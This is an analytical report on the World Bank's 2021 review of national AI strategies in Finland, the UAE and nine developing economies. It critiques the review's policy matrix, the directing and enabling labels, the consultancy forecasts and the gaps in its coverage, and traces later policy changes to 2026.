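# The World Bank's 2021 review of national AI strategies for development after COVID-19

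## What the World Bank reviewed and how

The World Bank lends money to the governments of developing countries and advises them on policy, now including artificial intelligence (AI). On its *Data and AI* services page, it offers governments help with data, cloud computing and the other things AI runs on. Its earlier work on AI includes *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Development in the Post-COVID-19 Era* (2021), a 46-page working paper on how eleven governments were trying to shape AI in their countries. The paper gives nine pages to Finland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and six pages to the other nine countries: India, China, Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Kazakhstan.

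A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, adopting and governing AI in its country. Strategies range from little more than an announcement to a comprehensive plan. *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), a World Bank handbook for officials, puts the number published worldwide at more than 75. It also separates strategy, which sets a vision and priorities, from policy, which turns these into specific rules and initiatives. The 2021 review mostly analyzes policies, so it can include a country like Kazakhstan, which had no AI strategy at the time.

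### Why the Bank took up the subject

The Bank worried that developing countries would miss out. Over the previous decade, the United States and China had dominated investment in AI start-ups, and only a handful of other countries had attracted significant sums. Research output was similarly concentrated. More than half the people in the developing world lacked basic digital skills, few of the rest had advanced ones, and skilled workers were moving to high-income countries. The World Bank team added that South Korea, Canada and China, which had all adopted AI early and broadly, also had a national strategic direction for it. This is weak evidence that strategies work, because all three countries also had strong research and money to invest, and the team did not compare them with a similar country that had no strategy.

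The Bank relied on consultancies for estimates of AI's economic value. PwC had forecast in 2017 that AI would raise global GDP by 14% in 2030, an extra $15.7 trillion. Deloitte had forecast in 2019 that the global AI market would be worth $6.4 trillion by 2025. The figures aren't comparable, because one measures output across the whole economy and the other the size of a single market, and both predate the pandemic and ChatGPT. The Bank has since become more cautious about the size of the gains, but no less ambitious. *Harnessing AI for Development*, the opening chapter of its 2025 report on digital trends, described AI's future impacts as "highly uncertain" and expected modest benefits in the short term. The Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) raised the prospect of a century's development in a decade, if governments close gaps in power, connectivity,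 skills and institutions.

The divide has also turned out differently, at least in who uses AI. Middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's global traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), and still more than 40% in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Bjurman Bergman and Appaya put low-income countries' share of traffic to generative AI tools at about 1%. Traffic measures only use, though, and the 2021 worry was mostly about who invests in, studies and builds AI.

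### From nineteen cases to eleven

The project began before the pandemic. In January 2020 the World Bank issued *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Development*, a short note announcing a forthcoming report. The Bank promised nineteen case studies from developed and developing countries, and best practices drawn from them. It also promised a diagnostic tool that would classify countries by their digital development and AI maturity, and separate policy options for three stages of digital development, which it called emerging, transitioning and transforming.

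The stages describe a country's digital economy and are unrelated to the Bank's better-known income groups. A transitioning country has a baseline digital economy and is moving towards universal internet use. India and China are the examples in the 2021 review. A transforming country has a stable and widespread base of digital technology. Emerging countries rank below both. The team hardly uses these stages in the review, and instead describes the African and Latin American cases and Kazakhstan as "nascent", referring to the maturity of their AI ecosystems.

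The Bank engaged The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, to do the research and write a long background report. Zaki Khoury and Audrey Ariss were the core Bank team for that report, and Nicolas Miailhe, Yolanda Lannquist and three colleagues worked on it for The Future Society. Rami Amin, a consultant, joined the Bank's team to develop the shorter working paper. The Digital Development Partnership, a multi-donor fund, financed the work.

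The count of cases was still nineteen in Guermazi and Khoury's webinar slides, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Development* (2020), and in an undated post of the same title on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where the project team named the diagnostic tool as its next task. The World Bank later presented a working paper on eleven countries in *Global Development and the Digital Economy* (2021), a web page dated 10 May. The paper contains no diagnostic tool and no menu of policy options for each stage. The team left best practices and a framework for assessing a country's readiness for AI to future research, and did not explain what happened to the other eight cases.

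Web searches found no published copy of the background report or the tool, though the Bank's own repository may hold an unindexed one. The Bank was still planning a tool of this kind in 2025, when a handbook by Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, with substantial input from Lannquist, referred officials to a forthcoming "AI Country Diagnostic". A search for that name found no published version either. Officials can use the diagnostic questions in the handbook itself. The Bank also produced a readiness checklist in 2025, summarised in The Living Library's *Building Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, but designed it for individual public institutions, so it cannot be used to assess a whole country.

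### What COVID-19 contributes

The team gathered its evidence on national policies between February 2019 and July 2020. About three-quarters of that period had passed when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020. COVID-19 did not shape the domains and tools the team uses to sort policies, which come from research published in 2018 and from consultation within the project. None of them concerns health emergencies.

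The World Bank team uses the pandemic to introduce and motivate its review. It starts with examples of AI used against the virus, such as systems that tracked outbreaks, chatbots for checking symptoms, and early attempts to forecast vaccine demand and watch for adverse reactions. It then argues that AI could help developing countries rebuild once the pandemic subsided, which makes the divide in investment and skills more pressing. The team overstates one example when it credits AI-accelerated research with "yielding multiple vaccines in record time". It cites a single article for this, without trying to separate AI's part from that of money, earlier vaccine science or faster trials. The country comparisons don't depend on this claim, and most of the paper's findings would be the same if it left out the pandemic.

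### The method, step by step

The team first chose countries by the maturity of their AI ecosystem, level of digital development, geographic location and level of economic development, but it gives no thresholds or scores for these criteria. It covers Finland and the UAE at greater length as early adopters. Both ranked in the top twenty of a 2019 index of government AI readiness by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Because the team deliberately chose a varied set of countries, the sample can't show how common a practice is or what countries typically do.

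The team drew on available strategy and policy documents and on interviews with experts and advisers. It does not report how many people it interviewed. The footnotes cite one conversation, in May 2019, with a member of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank.

The team then sorted its findings along two dimensions. The first is the policy domain, meaning the goal a policy serves. The team based its eight domains on a 2018 survey of AI strategies by Tim Dutton and colleagues for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and on the European Commission's AI plan of the same year.

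| Policy domain | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Scientific research | New centres, hubs, partnerships or programmes for AI research |
| AI talent development | Training people at home, attracting and keeping people from abroad, funding AI degrees, teaching digital skills more widely |
| Entrepreneurial ecosystem | Lighter rules or taxes for start-ups, or direct funding for new AI firms |
| Standards for ethical or trustworthy AI | Measures for ethics, safety and security, such as privacy regulation, ethical guidelines and research into AI whose decisions people can explain |
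| Data access | Opening public datasets, building platforms for sharing data, setting rules for moving it |
| AI adoption in the public sector | Pilots, partnerships and staff training that bring AI into public services |
| Strategic sectoral targeting of AI | Spreading AI in chosen industries, including support for "national champions", firms that the state backs to lead a field |
| Building capabilities for AI governance | Advisory bodies, consultations and pilots through which a government learns about AI's opportunities and risks |

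The second dimension is the policy tool, the means a government uses to pursue a domain. The Future Society and the Bank developed the six tools together.

| Policy tool | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory reforms | Binding law, including intellectual property and competition rules, and "sandboxes" in which firms test products under relaxed rules |
| Expansion of public services and programmes | Education reform, state training schemes, open-data platforms, AI pilots in public services, better pay and benefits for public researchers |
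| Soft law, standards and industry self-regulation | Technical standards, norms and codes of conduct without legal force |
| Multi-stakeholder partnerships | Public consultations, joint work with industry on standards, public-private partnerships for key services |
| New centres and collaborations | Pooled research across regions, national centres of excellence, hubs that link small firms with industry and universities |
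| Strategic investments and funding | Public procurement, research grants, prizes, direct investment in start-ups, scholarships for master's and doctoral students in machine learning |

The team combined eight domains and six tools in a matrix of 48 cells. In each cell it recorded the role of government, for which it had defined three types. A directing government leads the design and execution of AI initiatives itself. An enabling government supports and convenes others, mainly by building a market and a body of rules in which private firms can innovate. A laissez-faire government leaves innovation to private markets, an approach the team considered uncommon among the leading adopters. The matrix allows only "directing", "enabling" and "no initiative", so it does not distinguish a government that stays out on principle from one that has not yet acted. The team published completed matrices,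 as coloured heat maps, only for Finland and the UAE, and covered the other nine countries only in prose.

The 2021 review uses "enabling" in a second sense, for policies that promote AI, as opposed to "constraining" policies, which limit its risks. This contrast doesn't depend on who is in charge of the policies, so a directing government can adopt enabling ones. The slides by Guermazi and Khoury list the contrast under a third dimension called "policy approaches", along with others such as top-down versus bottom-up and catching up versus leapfrogging. The 2021 matrix omits that dimension, but some of the contrasts remain in the country descriptions.

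### Placing a policy: an invented example

Suppose a government announces that it will fund fifty doctoral students in machine learning every year. The scheme would go in the cell where the row for AI talent development meets the column for strategic investments and funding. The team names funding for PhD programmes under the first, and scholarships for doctoral students in machine learning appear under the second.

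But the team also counts training and skills schemes as an expansion of public services and programmes, so scholarships that a ministry runs as a permanent programme could just as well go in that column. If the students have to work at a new national AI laboratory, the scheme could also go in a third column, new centres and collaborations, and a second row, scientific research, which means it could fill anywhere from one cell to six.

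The government's role is also hard to classify. A ministry that picks the topics and the students is directing, while one that tops up fellowships awarded by universities is probably enabling. However, in the section on China, the World Bank team lists scholarships for AI graduate students among its examples of a directing role, so funding them may be enough to count as directing.

The categories overlap because of how the team defined them. Domains are meant to be ends and tools the means, but the definitions of both include doctoral funding. Public consultations also appear under both a domain (capabilities for governance) and a tool (partnerships), so a country that holds a consultation fills the cell for that domain and tool almost by definition. The team acknowledges that some tools overlap and that one tool can serve several domains, but does not say whether a policy should then count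 once or several times.

### How much weight the method can bear

Documents show what a government has announced better than what it has carried out. The project team knew this, and in the OECD post it described Egypt, Ghana and Kazakhstan as countries with an embryonic strategy that "may not be dedicating resources towards implementation". The 2021 matrix does not record that information, so a funded scholarship with students enrolled could get the same colour as one that a minister has only mentioned in a speech. To distinguish such cases, governments using a 2026 worksheet from the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit mark each policy as absent, planned, in progress or implemented, and report whether the strategy has its own budget line (OECD, 2026).

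Published strategies can also understate how much governments use AI, because a review of them would miss officials who use it without a policy requiring them to. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, a blog post on a survey of 60 economies, reports that adoption inside government is often informal and that access to AI tools has outpaced official guidance.

Nobody outside the project can repeat the coding, because the working paper gives no coding rules. It does not state what evidence moves a cell from "enabling" to "directing", who made the judgements, or whether a second person checked them. The heat maps also rest on longer country reviews in the background report, including details that the team left out of the published summaries. Readers cannot trace a cell to its source without that report.

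The team concedes that it may have missed some policies, and that others might reach different conclusions about the "magnitude of government interventions" in the heat maps. The second concession is significant because the colours record the extent of government involvement. The categories are sounder than the colours, and work well as a checklist of things a government might do about AI, even for an official who accepts none of the 96 judgements. The broad distinction between directing and enabling persists in later work on the World Bank's *Let's Talk Development* blog, where researchers sort countries into three models of coordination, one of them state-led, with Singapore as the example.

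## Finland and the United Arab Emirates compared

Finland and the UAE both started early, in 2017, when Finland launched a national AI programme and the UAE appointed a minister for AI. Both governments wanted their country to lead in using the technology. Finland asked companies, researchers and officials what to do, while the UAE's leaders set a target and picked industries. The World Bank team therefore describes Finland's government as mostly enabling and the UAE's as more directing. This contrast has some basis, but the labels exaggerate it, since Finland also spent public money directly and the UAE relied heavily on partnerships with companies.

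### Finland

In May 2017 Mika Lintilä, Finland's minister of economic affairs, appointed a steering group to work out how the country could become a leader in applying AI. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, chaired it. By October the group had made eight recommendations, which the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment published as *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They covered business competitiveness, data, faster adoption, expertise, investment, public services, public-private cooperation and Finland's standing abroad. The group thought Finland had good data and expertise but limited resources and a small home market.

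The ministry published the group's final report, *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence*, in 2019. By then the group had added three actions, on the future of work, ethics and security, bringing the total to eleven. The report reviews progress, gives advice and leaves the next stage to the next government. The World Bank team treats it as Finland's national strategy, but much of it consists of a working group's recommendations to the state.

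The consultations are the team's main evidence that Finland worked from the bottom up. Companies, public bodies, research institutes, employers and employees had representatives in the steering group or its sub-groups, and citizens could join discussions online. More than 100 experts took part in the sub-groups. *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* (Radu, 2021) compared twelve national strategies, including those of Finland and the UAE, and found Finland's unusual in mentioning cooperation with individual people. But it also cites Finland as a country that handed the drafting to a group of experts, and Ala-Pietilä as an example of business leaders' influence on the drafting. Finland's "bottom-up" process seems to have involved mostly experts and industry, with some input from the public.

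The AI Finland Ethics Challenge is the clearest example of Finland's approach. Its organisers invited companies to write ethical guidelines based on their own work and share them with each other, rather than issuing principles for them to follow. In the World Bank's matrix, the programme belongs in the row for ethical or trustworthy AI and the column for soft law and self-regulation, with the government in an enabling role. Its weakness is that companies set their own standards and no outside body was required to enforce them.

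Finland has too few people to support large digital platforms on its own, so its government backed designs that could work across the European Union, such as MyData, a platform and model for managing personal data. The Finnish Center for AI, a research centre, also gave Finnish researchers and companies more computing power by setting up a joint technology centre with the chipmaker Nvidia.

Finland's government announced €160 million for AI in 2018. According to the World Bank team, this included €34 million for the AI Business programme. The team also states that the programme could give €100 million over four years to companies doing AI research and development, plus €60 million in capital loans to business ventures called "growth engines". The last two amounts make up the full €160 million, so the €34 million is probably part of the €100 million. NordForsk's *National AI Strategies in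 the Nordic Countries* also reports €100 million over four years for AI Business, as well as €8.3 million for the Finnish Center for AI in 2019–2022.

AI Business is harder to place in the matrix than the Ethics Challenge. Its grants to start-ups belong where the entrepreneurial ecosystem row meets the strategic investments and funding column, but its research grants to larger companies could also go in the scientific research row. The government's role is also uncertain. Funding private firms seems enabling, but the team classifies China's direct funding for start-up accelerators as directing.

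### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE appointed a Minister of State for AI in October 2017 and set up a council for AI in March 2018, before its cabinet adopted the strategy in April 2019. Having a minister for AI was unusual, as most of the governments in Radu's comparison gave the work to existing ministries or new advisory bodies.

The government wanted the UAE to be one of the leading nations in AI by 2031, and set eight objectives:

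1. Build a reputation as a destination for AI.
2. Make priority sectors more competitive by deploying AI in them.
3. Develop a fertile ecosystem for AI.
4. Adopt AI across government services.
5. Attract and train people for the jobs that AI makes possible.
6. Bring leading researchers to work with target industries.
7. Provide the data and infrastructure that a test bed for AI needs.
8. Ensure strong governance and effective regulation.

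The UAE's priority sectors were resources and energy, logistics and transport, tourism and hospitality, healthcare, and cybersecurity. It planned to start from its existing strengths in industry and government services, then move into areas where it hoped to lead, such as data sharing.

Foreign talent was central to the UAE's approach. The government invested in acquiring whole teams from other regions and gave them incentives to develop their products in the UAE. It also partnered with companies to train students and government employees. Finland included attracting foreign experts in one of its key actions too, so the two countries differed mainly in emphasis. The Finnish group focused more on adults already in work. It recommended more online courses and asked the government to explore a learning voucher or account for every Finn of working age.

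Despite the eighth objective, the World Bank team found little reference to binding law in the UAE's strategy. The government relied on ethical frameworks and toolkits instead. Finland and most other early adopters took a similar approach. Radu found that ten of the twelve strategies, all except the Chinese and American ones, emphasised ethical principles, and that governments generally placed very few limits on AI.

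The World Bank team gives no public budget for the UAE's strategy but reports $2.15 billion in AI transactions in the country between 2008 and 2018, second only to Turkey in the region. That sum includes mergers, acquisitions and other investments, so it can't be compared with Finland's €160 million of public money.

### The comparison and the heat maps

The World Bank team concludes that both governments took an active role, investing in research, talent and AI in public services and working closely with companies. Finland's approach was mostly bottom-up, while the UAE's was a "hybrid" with more initiatives from the top. The UAE government also pushed harder to recruit abroad and did more to decide which industries should adopt AI.

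The two heat maps break this down by domain and tool, but show only a colour for each cell. The written comparison is more useful to a policymaker because it at least names some of the measures.

### Do the labels hold?

The review later explains the difference in terms of the tools that governments use. Finland is its example of an enabling approach, which is built on regulation, policy reform, soft law and partnerships. The UAE is its example of a directing approach, which focuses on strategic investments, direct funding and new centres.

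The team's evidence doesn't fit this contrast well. The public funding it documents in most detail is Finnish, as is the new computing centre. Much of its evidence on the UAE concerns partnerships, such as Think AI, a series of roundtables with companies, as well as a planned accelerator for AI start-ups and incentives for multinational firms. The summary of Finland's case also leaves out AuroraAI, a national network of digital services built around events in people's lives. Finland's finance ministry launched and ran the project, which looks a lot like government direction.

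The labels work better if they describe who decides where AI should be used. Finland's government chose to fund AI and gave companies a large part in writing the ethical guidelines, but the team reports no list of favoured industries. The UAE's government named five sectors and put a minister in charge. Used this way, the labels still distinguish the two countries, but they don't show how much a government spends or how closely it works with business.

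In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) coded 1,829 policy measures in the strategies of 22 countries and the EU, and scored each strategy from 0 to 1 on its closeness to four types of state. Finland scored 0.73 as an "entrepreneurial state", one that actively drives the development of a technology. China, which the World Bank team treats as a directing government, scored 0.71. Finland scored only 0.43 as a state that promotes self-regulation, so the Ethics Challenge may be less typical of its policy than it looks.

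These scores don't prove that Finland takes a directing role. The entrepreneurial type includes building networks and informing the public, which the World Bank team would probably call enabling, and the scoring gives small and large measures equal weight. The researchers also allow a country to belong to several types at once, and Finland scored 0.62 as a regulatory state. They did not include the UAE, but their entrepreneurial type includes governments that act as a main customer for new technology, and Radu describes the UAE as planning to be the first buyer. The researchers might well have put the two countries in the same category.

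### Later classifications

Sorting strategies by their content shows a different pattern again. In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, a Brookings study, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) rated 34 countries as high, medium or low on six subjects, including data management and AI governance. Finland was rated medium on data management and the UAE low. The UAE's ratings on all six subjects were identical to Sweden's, one of only three exact matches in the study.

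The UAE's match with Sweden should make readers cautious. Sweden is in the group that doesn't plan to focus on any industry, so the UAE must be there too, even though its government named five priority sectors. The method probably explains this. The researchers recorded whether a strategy mentioned each item on a list and then put the country in the nearest group, so a country with a few target industries can end up in the same group as one with none.

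*How countries write their AI futures*, a 2026 LSE Business Review article by Antoine and Chalmers, is the most recent of these studies. It scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Finland and the UAE fell into a small "low-salience" group with Cyprus, Jamaica and Malawi. The strategies in this group touch only lightly on each theme.

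This doesn't mean that the two governments behave alike. The scores measure what a text emphasises, so a short or narrow document can score low whatever the government is doing. The Finnish group's 2019 report has separate chapters on competitiveness, data, public services, work and ethics, so the low score probably comes from a later and narrower text. Antoine and Chalmers point out that a country's position depends on the document chosen. The United States, they say, would be in different places under its 2025 action plan and its March 2026 legislative recommendations.

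Researchers at GIGA, a German research institute, look at political systems and come closer to the World Bank's view of the UAE. They list the UAE with China, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia among autocracies with a "state-led model of AI governance", and add that these states are integrating AI with military and surveillance capabilities. The World Bank team does not discuss military or surveillance uses in its account of the UAE. That is a serious omission in a study of the government's role, because state direction of AI poses very different risks in surveillance than in healthcare.

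### The forecasts

For Finland, the World Bank team quotes a 2018 estimate by Microsoft and PwC that AI would add €20 billion, or 8%, to GDP by 2023. For the UAE, it quotes a PwC estimate that AI would contribute 13.6% of GDP in 2030. Both companies have a commercial interest in such forecasts, since Microsoft sells AI and PwC advises companies on using it.

The forecast for Finland was that by 2023 the economy would produce 8% more than it would have without AI. Finland's whole economy grew by much less than 8% in real terms between 2018 and 2023. This doesn't strictly refute the forecast, because total GDP can't isolate the effect of AI and the pandemic reduced output during that period. But for the forecast to be right, the economy would have had to shrink by several percent without AI, which is hard to believe, especially as ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022. The World Bank team warns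 that PwC's modelling for the UAE predates the pandemic, but doesn't give the same warning about the Finnish figure, which is just as old.

It is too early to judge the UAE forecast, but the other evidence in the paper gives it little support. The market research firm IDC predicted that direct spending on AI systems in the UAE would reach only $73 million in 2020, so almost all of the predicted gain depended on later growth. In a 2020 survey, 68% of UAE business leaders said that AI and automation would matter even more to their companies after COVID-19, but the survey measured expectations rather than output.

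### Policy since the review

Finland had already started a new AI programme when the World Bank published its paper. In November 2020 Lintilä appointed another steering group, for Artificial Intelligence 4.0, a programme aimed at industry. According to Demos Helsinki, a think tank that supported its working groups, the goal was for Finnish industry to be clean, efficient and digital by 2030. The ministry published the final report, *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme* (2022), on the theme of a "twin transition", both digital and green.

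The OECD lists newer Finnish initiatives, including a roadmap for data centres and a vision for AI in health and social care up to 2035. About 300 people from the sector helped develop the health vision in May 2025, through an online discussion and two workshops. They imagined AI coordinating preventive care and making some decisions independently, and recommended changes to legislation, skills and data. Finland still consults widely, but it now plans for particular sectors, as the UAE did from the start. As an EU member, Finland must also apply the AI Act, so its companies can no longer rely on voluntary guidelines alone.

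The UAE has kept its original target. *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), an Ethos article from Singapore's Civil Service College, still describes the country's goal as becoming an "AI destination" by 2031.

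## Nine developing and emerging economies

The other nine governments are harder to label as directing or enabling, though China's comes closest to directing. In the seven countries with nascent AI ecosystems, the World Bank team found a mix of top-down and bottom-up measures, many of which supported technology or start-ups in general rather than AI. The team's evidence stops in July 2020, so its summaries are most useful as a record of where these governments started.

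### India and China

In both India and China, the central government set the priorities and relied on local governments to carry them out. India's government asked NITI Aayog, its think tank, to write the strategy, which came out in 2018. NITI Aayog picked sectors where AI might ease development problems and suggested uses such as computer vision for managing traffic and language technology to help people and systems communicate across states. China's government wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

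China spent and intervened more. According to the World Bank review, its government funded start-ups directly, paid for scholarships and prizes, set up research centres and limited foreign companies' access to the Chinese market. It also supported supercomputing and quantum computing, and encouraged leading companies to acquire chip technology through deals with foreign firms. From 2018 it publicly backed several "AI champions": Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for urban management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech.

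India's government planned to provide infrastructure and a good environment for AI, and expected private companies to lead in putting it to use. NITI Aayog also consulted widely with academics and with technical and industry experts, while the team found less evidence of consultation in China. The contrast is plausible, but the team's source on India's consultations is an interview with a member of NITI Aayog itself. The team cites no similar interview for China, so it may have missed some consultation there.

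The World Bank's review also quotes a description of China's approach as "experiment first and regulate later". This description soon became outdated, as China introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, before most other governments had binding rules on either.

### Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa

The African countries each had a collection of separate initiatives. Kenya had a taskforce on blockchain and AI. Ghana had no AI strategy, but its president had proposed a broader strategy for science, technology and innovation. South Africa led the continent in adopting AI, mostly because of its private start-ups.

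Egypt had gone furthest towards a strategy. Its technology minister had recently announced one with four pillars: AI in government, AI in key development sectors, skills and research, and cooperation with other countries. The World Bank team nevertheless concludes that none of the four countries had a single, comprehensive AI strategy like those of Finland and the UAE, though it doesn't explain what Egypt's lacked.

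Governments mainly contributed by investing in hubs and education. Ghana's government put $10 million into a National Entrepreneurship and Innovation Plan, but the plan supported new businesses of all kinds, so the sum is a poor measure of its spending on AI. Much of the AI training came from outside government. In South Africa, private associations organised conferences such as the Deep Learning Indaba, which taught modern AI techniques. The team links this bottom-up pattern to low levels of human development, but it doesn't test the link, and Finland, a highly developed country, also took a mostly bottom-up approach.

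### Argentina, Brazil and Kazakhstan

Argentina, Brazil and Kazakhstan were at different stages of writing a strategy. Argentina had published Plan ArgenIA in 2019 but had not formally approved it. Officials had taken advice from companies, scientists, non-profits and international organisations, and hoped to build supercomputing capacity with private partners. The plan covered research, economic development, inclusiveness, sustainability and privacy.

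Brazil's government opened a public consultation on its proposed AI strategy in December 2019. It had also created eight AI laboratories for priority areas, including cybersecurity, connected devices and public administration. Its wider digital policy gave priority to healthcare, agriculture and smart cities. The government adopted its AI strategy in April 2021, a month before the World Bank published its paper, but too late to be included.

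Kazakhstan had no AI strategy and treated AI as part of a general plan to modernise the economy. Ministries led the adoption of AI in their own sectors, sometimes with technology companies. The government had also given more than 600 start-up projects nearly $47 million in grants and loans, an average of less than $80,000 each. The review doesn't report how many of the projects involved AI.

### Enabling and constraining policies

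The World Bank team claims that nascent countries "more often prioritize enabling policies over constraining ones". Yet one page earlier, it describes constraining policies, which limit AI's risks, in three of the seven nascent countries. Ghana had passed a Data Protection Act in 2012, Egypt had passed a similar law in 2020, and Kenya ran its open data portal under a data protection law.

The two statements are compatible if "more often" refers to the number of initiatives, since hubs, grants and training schemes outnumber data protection laws. But a count of initiatives understates how much a government constrains AI, because one law can apply to every organisation that handles personal data, while a start-up grant affects a single firm. The review doesn't publish such a count.

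The team also missed some laws. Argentina passed a data protection law in 2000, Kazakhstan and South Africa in 2013, and Brazil in 2018, so all seven nascent countries had one by the time the paper appeared. The team considered China and India more advanced, but China did not pass a comprehensive data protection law until 2021, and India did not pass one until 2023.

These laws are only limited evidence of constraints on AI. Most of them were not written with AI in mind, and a law may have little effect if the regulator has few staff. They also leave out risks that don't depend on personal data, such as unsafe products or job losses. A fairer version of the team's claim would be that nascent countries had few constraining policies *specific to AI*, which was true of most countries in 2020, including Finland and the UAE.

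### Comparing levels of digital development

The World Bank team compares countries by how developed their digital economies are. Transitioning countries such as India and China tend to act in many domains at once. They support research, build digital infrastructure, work with start-ups, try out AI in government and begin to address ethical questions.

Countries between the transitioning and transforming stages go further. They support hardware as well as software, reform education to spread digital skills, and can assess how AI affects their economies. Some also back national champions or build platforms for sharing data with companies. The team doesn't name any countries in this position, but much of the description fits China, which the team has just used as an example of a transitioning country.

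The World Bank team is more tentative about Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. It argues that their governments have less capability and fewer resources to drive AI nationally, and calls for more research on what such governments can do. In its earlier post for the OECD, it also doubted whether a government with little capacity could set a country's direction on AI.

This explanation makes sense, but the team gives no figures on AI budgets or staff to support it. It also groups very different countries together. South Africa had a strong start-up scene and led Africa in AI adoption, while Ghana had no AI strategy. Argentina, Brazil and Kazakhstan are also nascent, but the team leaves them out when it discusses weak foundations. A policymaker in one of those three would struggle to know which advice applies.

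### Income groups

The team considered economic development when choosing countries, but didn't compare them by income. The World Bank's official list for its 2021 financial year, which began in July 2020, allows that comparison because it sorts economies by gross national income (GNI) per person in 2019.

| Income group | GNI per person | Countries in the 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,035 or less | None |
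| Lower-middle | $1,036 to $4,045 | Egypt, Ghana, India, Kenya |
| Upper-middle | $4,046 to $12,535 | Argentina, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, South Africa |
| High | $12,536 or more | Finland, United Arab Emirates |

Countries in the same income group could differ considerably in digital development. India was in the same group as Egypt, Ghana and Kenya, but its government was active in far more domains, probably partly because a country of more than a billion people can afford national research programmes even if most of its people are poor. China and South Africa also shared an income group, despite the gap between their AI industries.

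The bigger problem is that none of the eleven cases is a low-income economy. There were 29 on the list, 23 of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. The review therefore can't show what the poorest governments were doing about AI, which of its six policy tools they could afford, or whether a national AI strategy is a good use of officials' time in a country where most people lack electricity. Findings from Ghana or Kenya may not apply to the poorest countries, because both had more to build on. Google, for example, had chosen Ghana for an AI research centre in 2018.

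The published review does not cover the policies of Mozambique, then a low-income country, or of any country as poor. This omission is awkward for a project about development, especially since the World Bank team opened its OECD post by asking readers to imagine a farmer in Mozambique using AI to find out what was damaging her crops.

More recent evidence suggests that the poorest countries are still far behind in writing strategies. Roxana Radu, who compared twelve national strategies in 2021, has since studied strategies worldwide in a working paper for the World Bank. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies* (2026) introduced the paper in August. A World Bank map based on her work shows that more than 80 countries had published a strategy by June 2026. More than half of high-income countries had one, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income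 countries that did.

Ethiopia has a strategy too, but the Bank had not assigned it to an income group for 2025. It was on the 2020–21 list of low-income countries, and counting it as one would raise the total to two. The map mostly covers separate AI strategies whose full text is online. Some of the other low-income countries may deal with AI in a broader digital plan, as Ghana did in 2020, and would not appear on the map.

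### The nine countries in 2025–26

Most of the nine governments now have a more developed AI policy than the one the World Bank team described.

- **India** runs the IndiaAI Mission, which offers start-ups and researchers cheaper computing power. This is the kind of direct support that the team associated more with China.
- **China** still has its 2030 target. In August 2025 its State Council added an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life.
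- **Egypt** published a second strategy in January 2025, covering the years to 2030.
- **Ghana** now has a detailed national framework for AI, after having none at the time of the review.
- **Kenya** has a strategy for 2025–2030. Rawat, He and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Billion AI Index*, highlight its plan for community "Digital Innovation Hubs", which are meant to bring AI to small businesses and underserved groups.
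- **South Africa** withdrew its draft policy in April 2026 and is rewriting it.
- **Argentina** has shifted its attention to infrastructure. In December 2024 President Javier Milei's government announced a nuclear energy plan, partly to power AI data centres.
- **Brazil** followed its 2021 strategy with an investment plan for 2024–2028.
- **Kazakhstan** adopted a plan for AI development in 2024 and passed a law on AI in November 2025. It has gone from having no strategy to having binding rules.

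South Africa's government published its draft AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. Sixteen days later, communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), a report from the government news agency SAnews, quotes him as saying that this was "not a mere technical issue" and reports his view that it had damaged the draft's credibility. The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy and set national standards for the ethical use of AI, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

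The new version of South Africa's AI policy is due before the cabinet by March 2027, months later than promised, and the public can comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). South Africa has some of the continent's strongest AI companies, but it will probably spend most of 2027 without a final policy, which shows that a busy private sector doesn't guarantee that a government can produce one. This partly supports the World Bank team's concern about capacity, although careless checking can happen in any government.

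### Development and risk in African strategies

African governments have published many more AI policy documents since 2020. The OECD notes that their common priorities include skills, economic diversification and building technology at home. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) tested whether these goals still get more attention than AI's risks. They read strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen African countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated how strongly each country's documents emphasised development and safety.

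All thirteen countries scored "high" on development. Safety scores varied much more, and only Nigeria and Morocco scored "high" on both. The four countries from the World Bank's review came out as follows:

| Country | Tone | Emphasis on development | Attention to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | High | Low |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | High | Medium-high |
| Kenya | Instrumental | High | Medium-high |
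| South Africa | Cautious | High | Medium |

"Instrumental" means that a government presents AI as a development tool that needs managing. Development therefore still comes first in all four countries, but only Egypt's government pays little attention to risk. The public statements show a similar pattern for the other three. Iluobe and Selvan, who analysed no Egyptian statements, class Kenya and South Africa as "governance advocates", which stress ethics and regulation, and put Ghana in a more balanced category.

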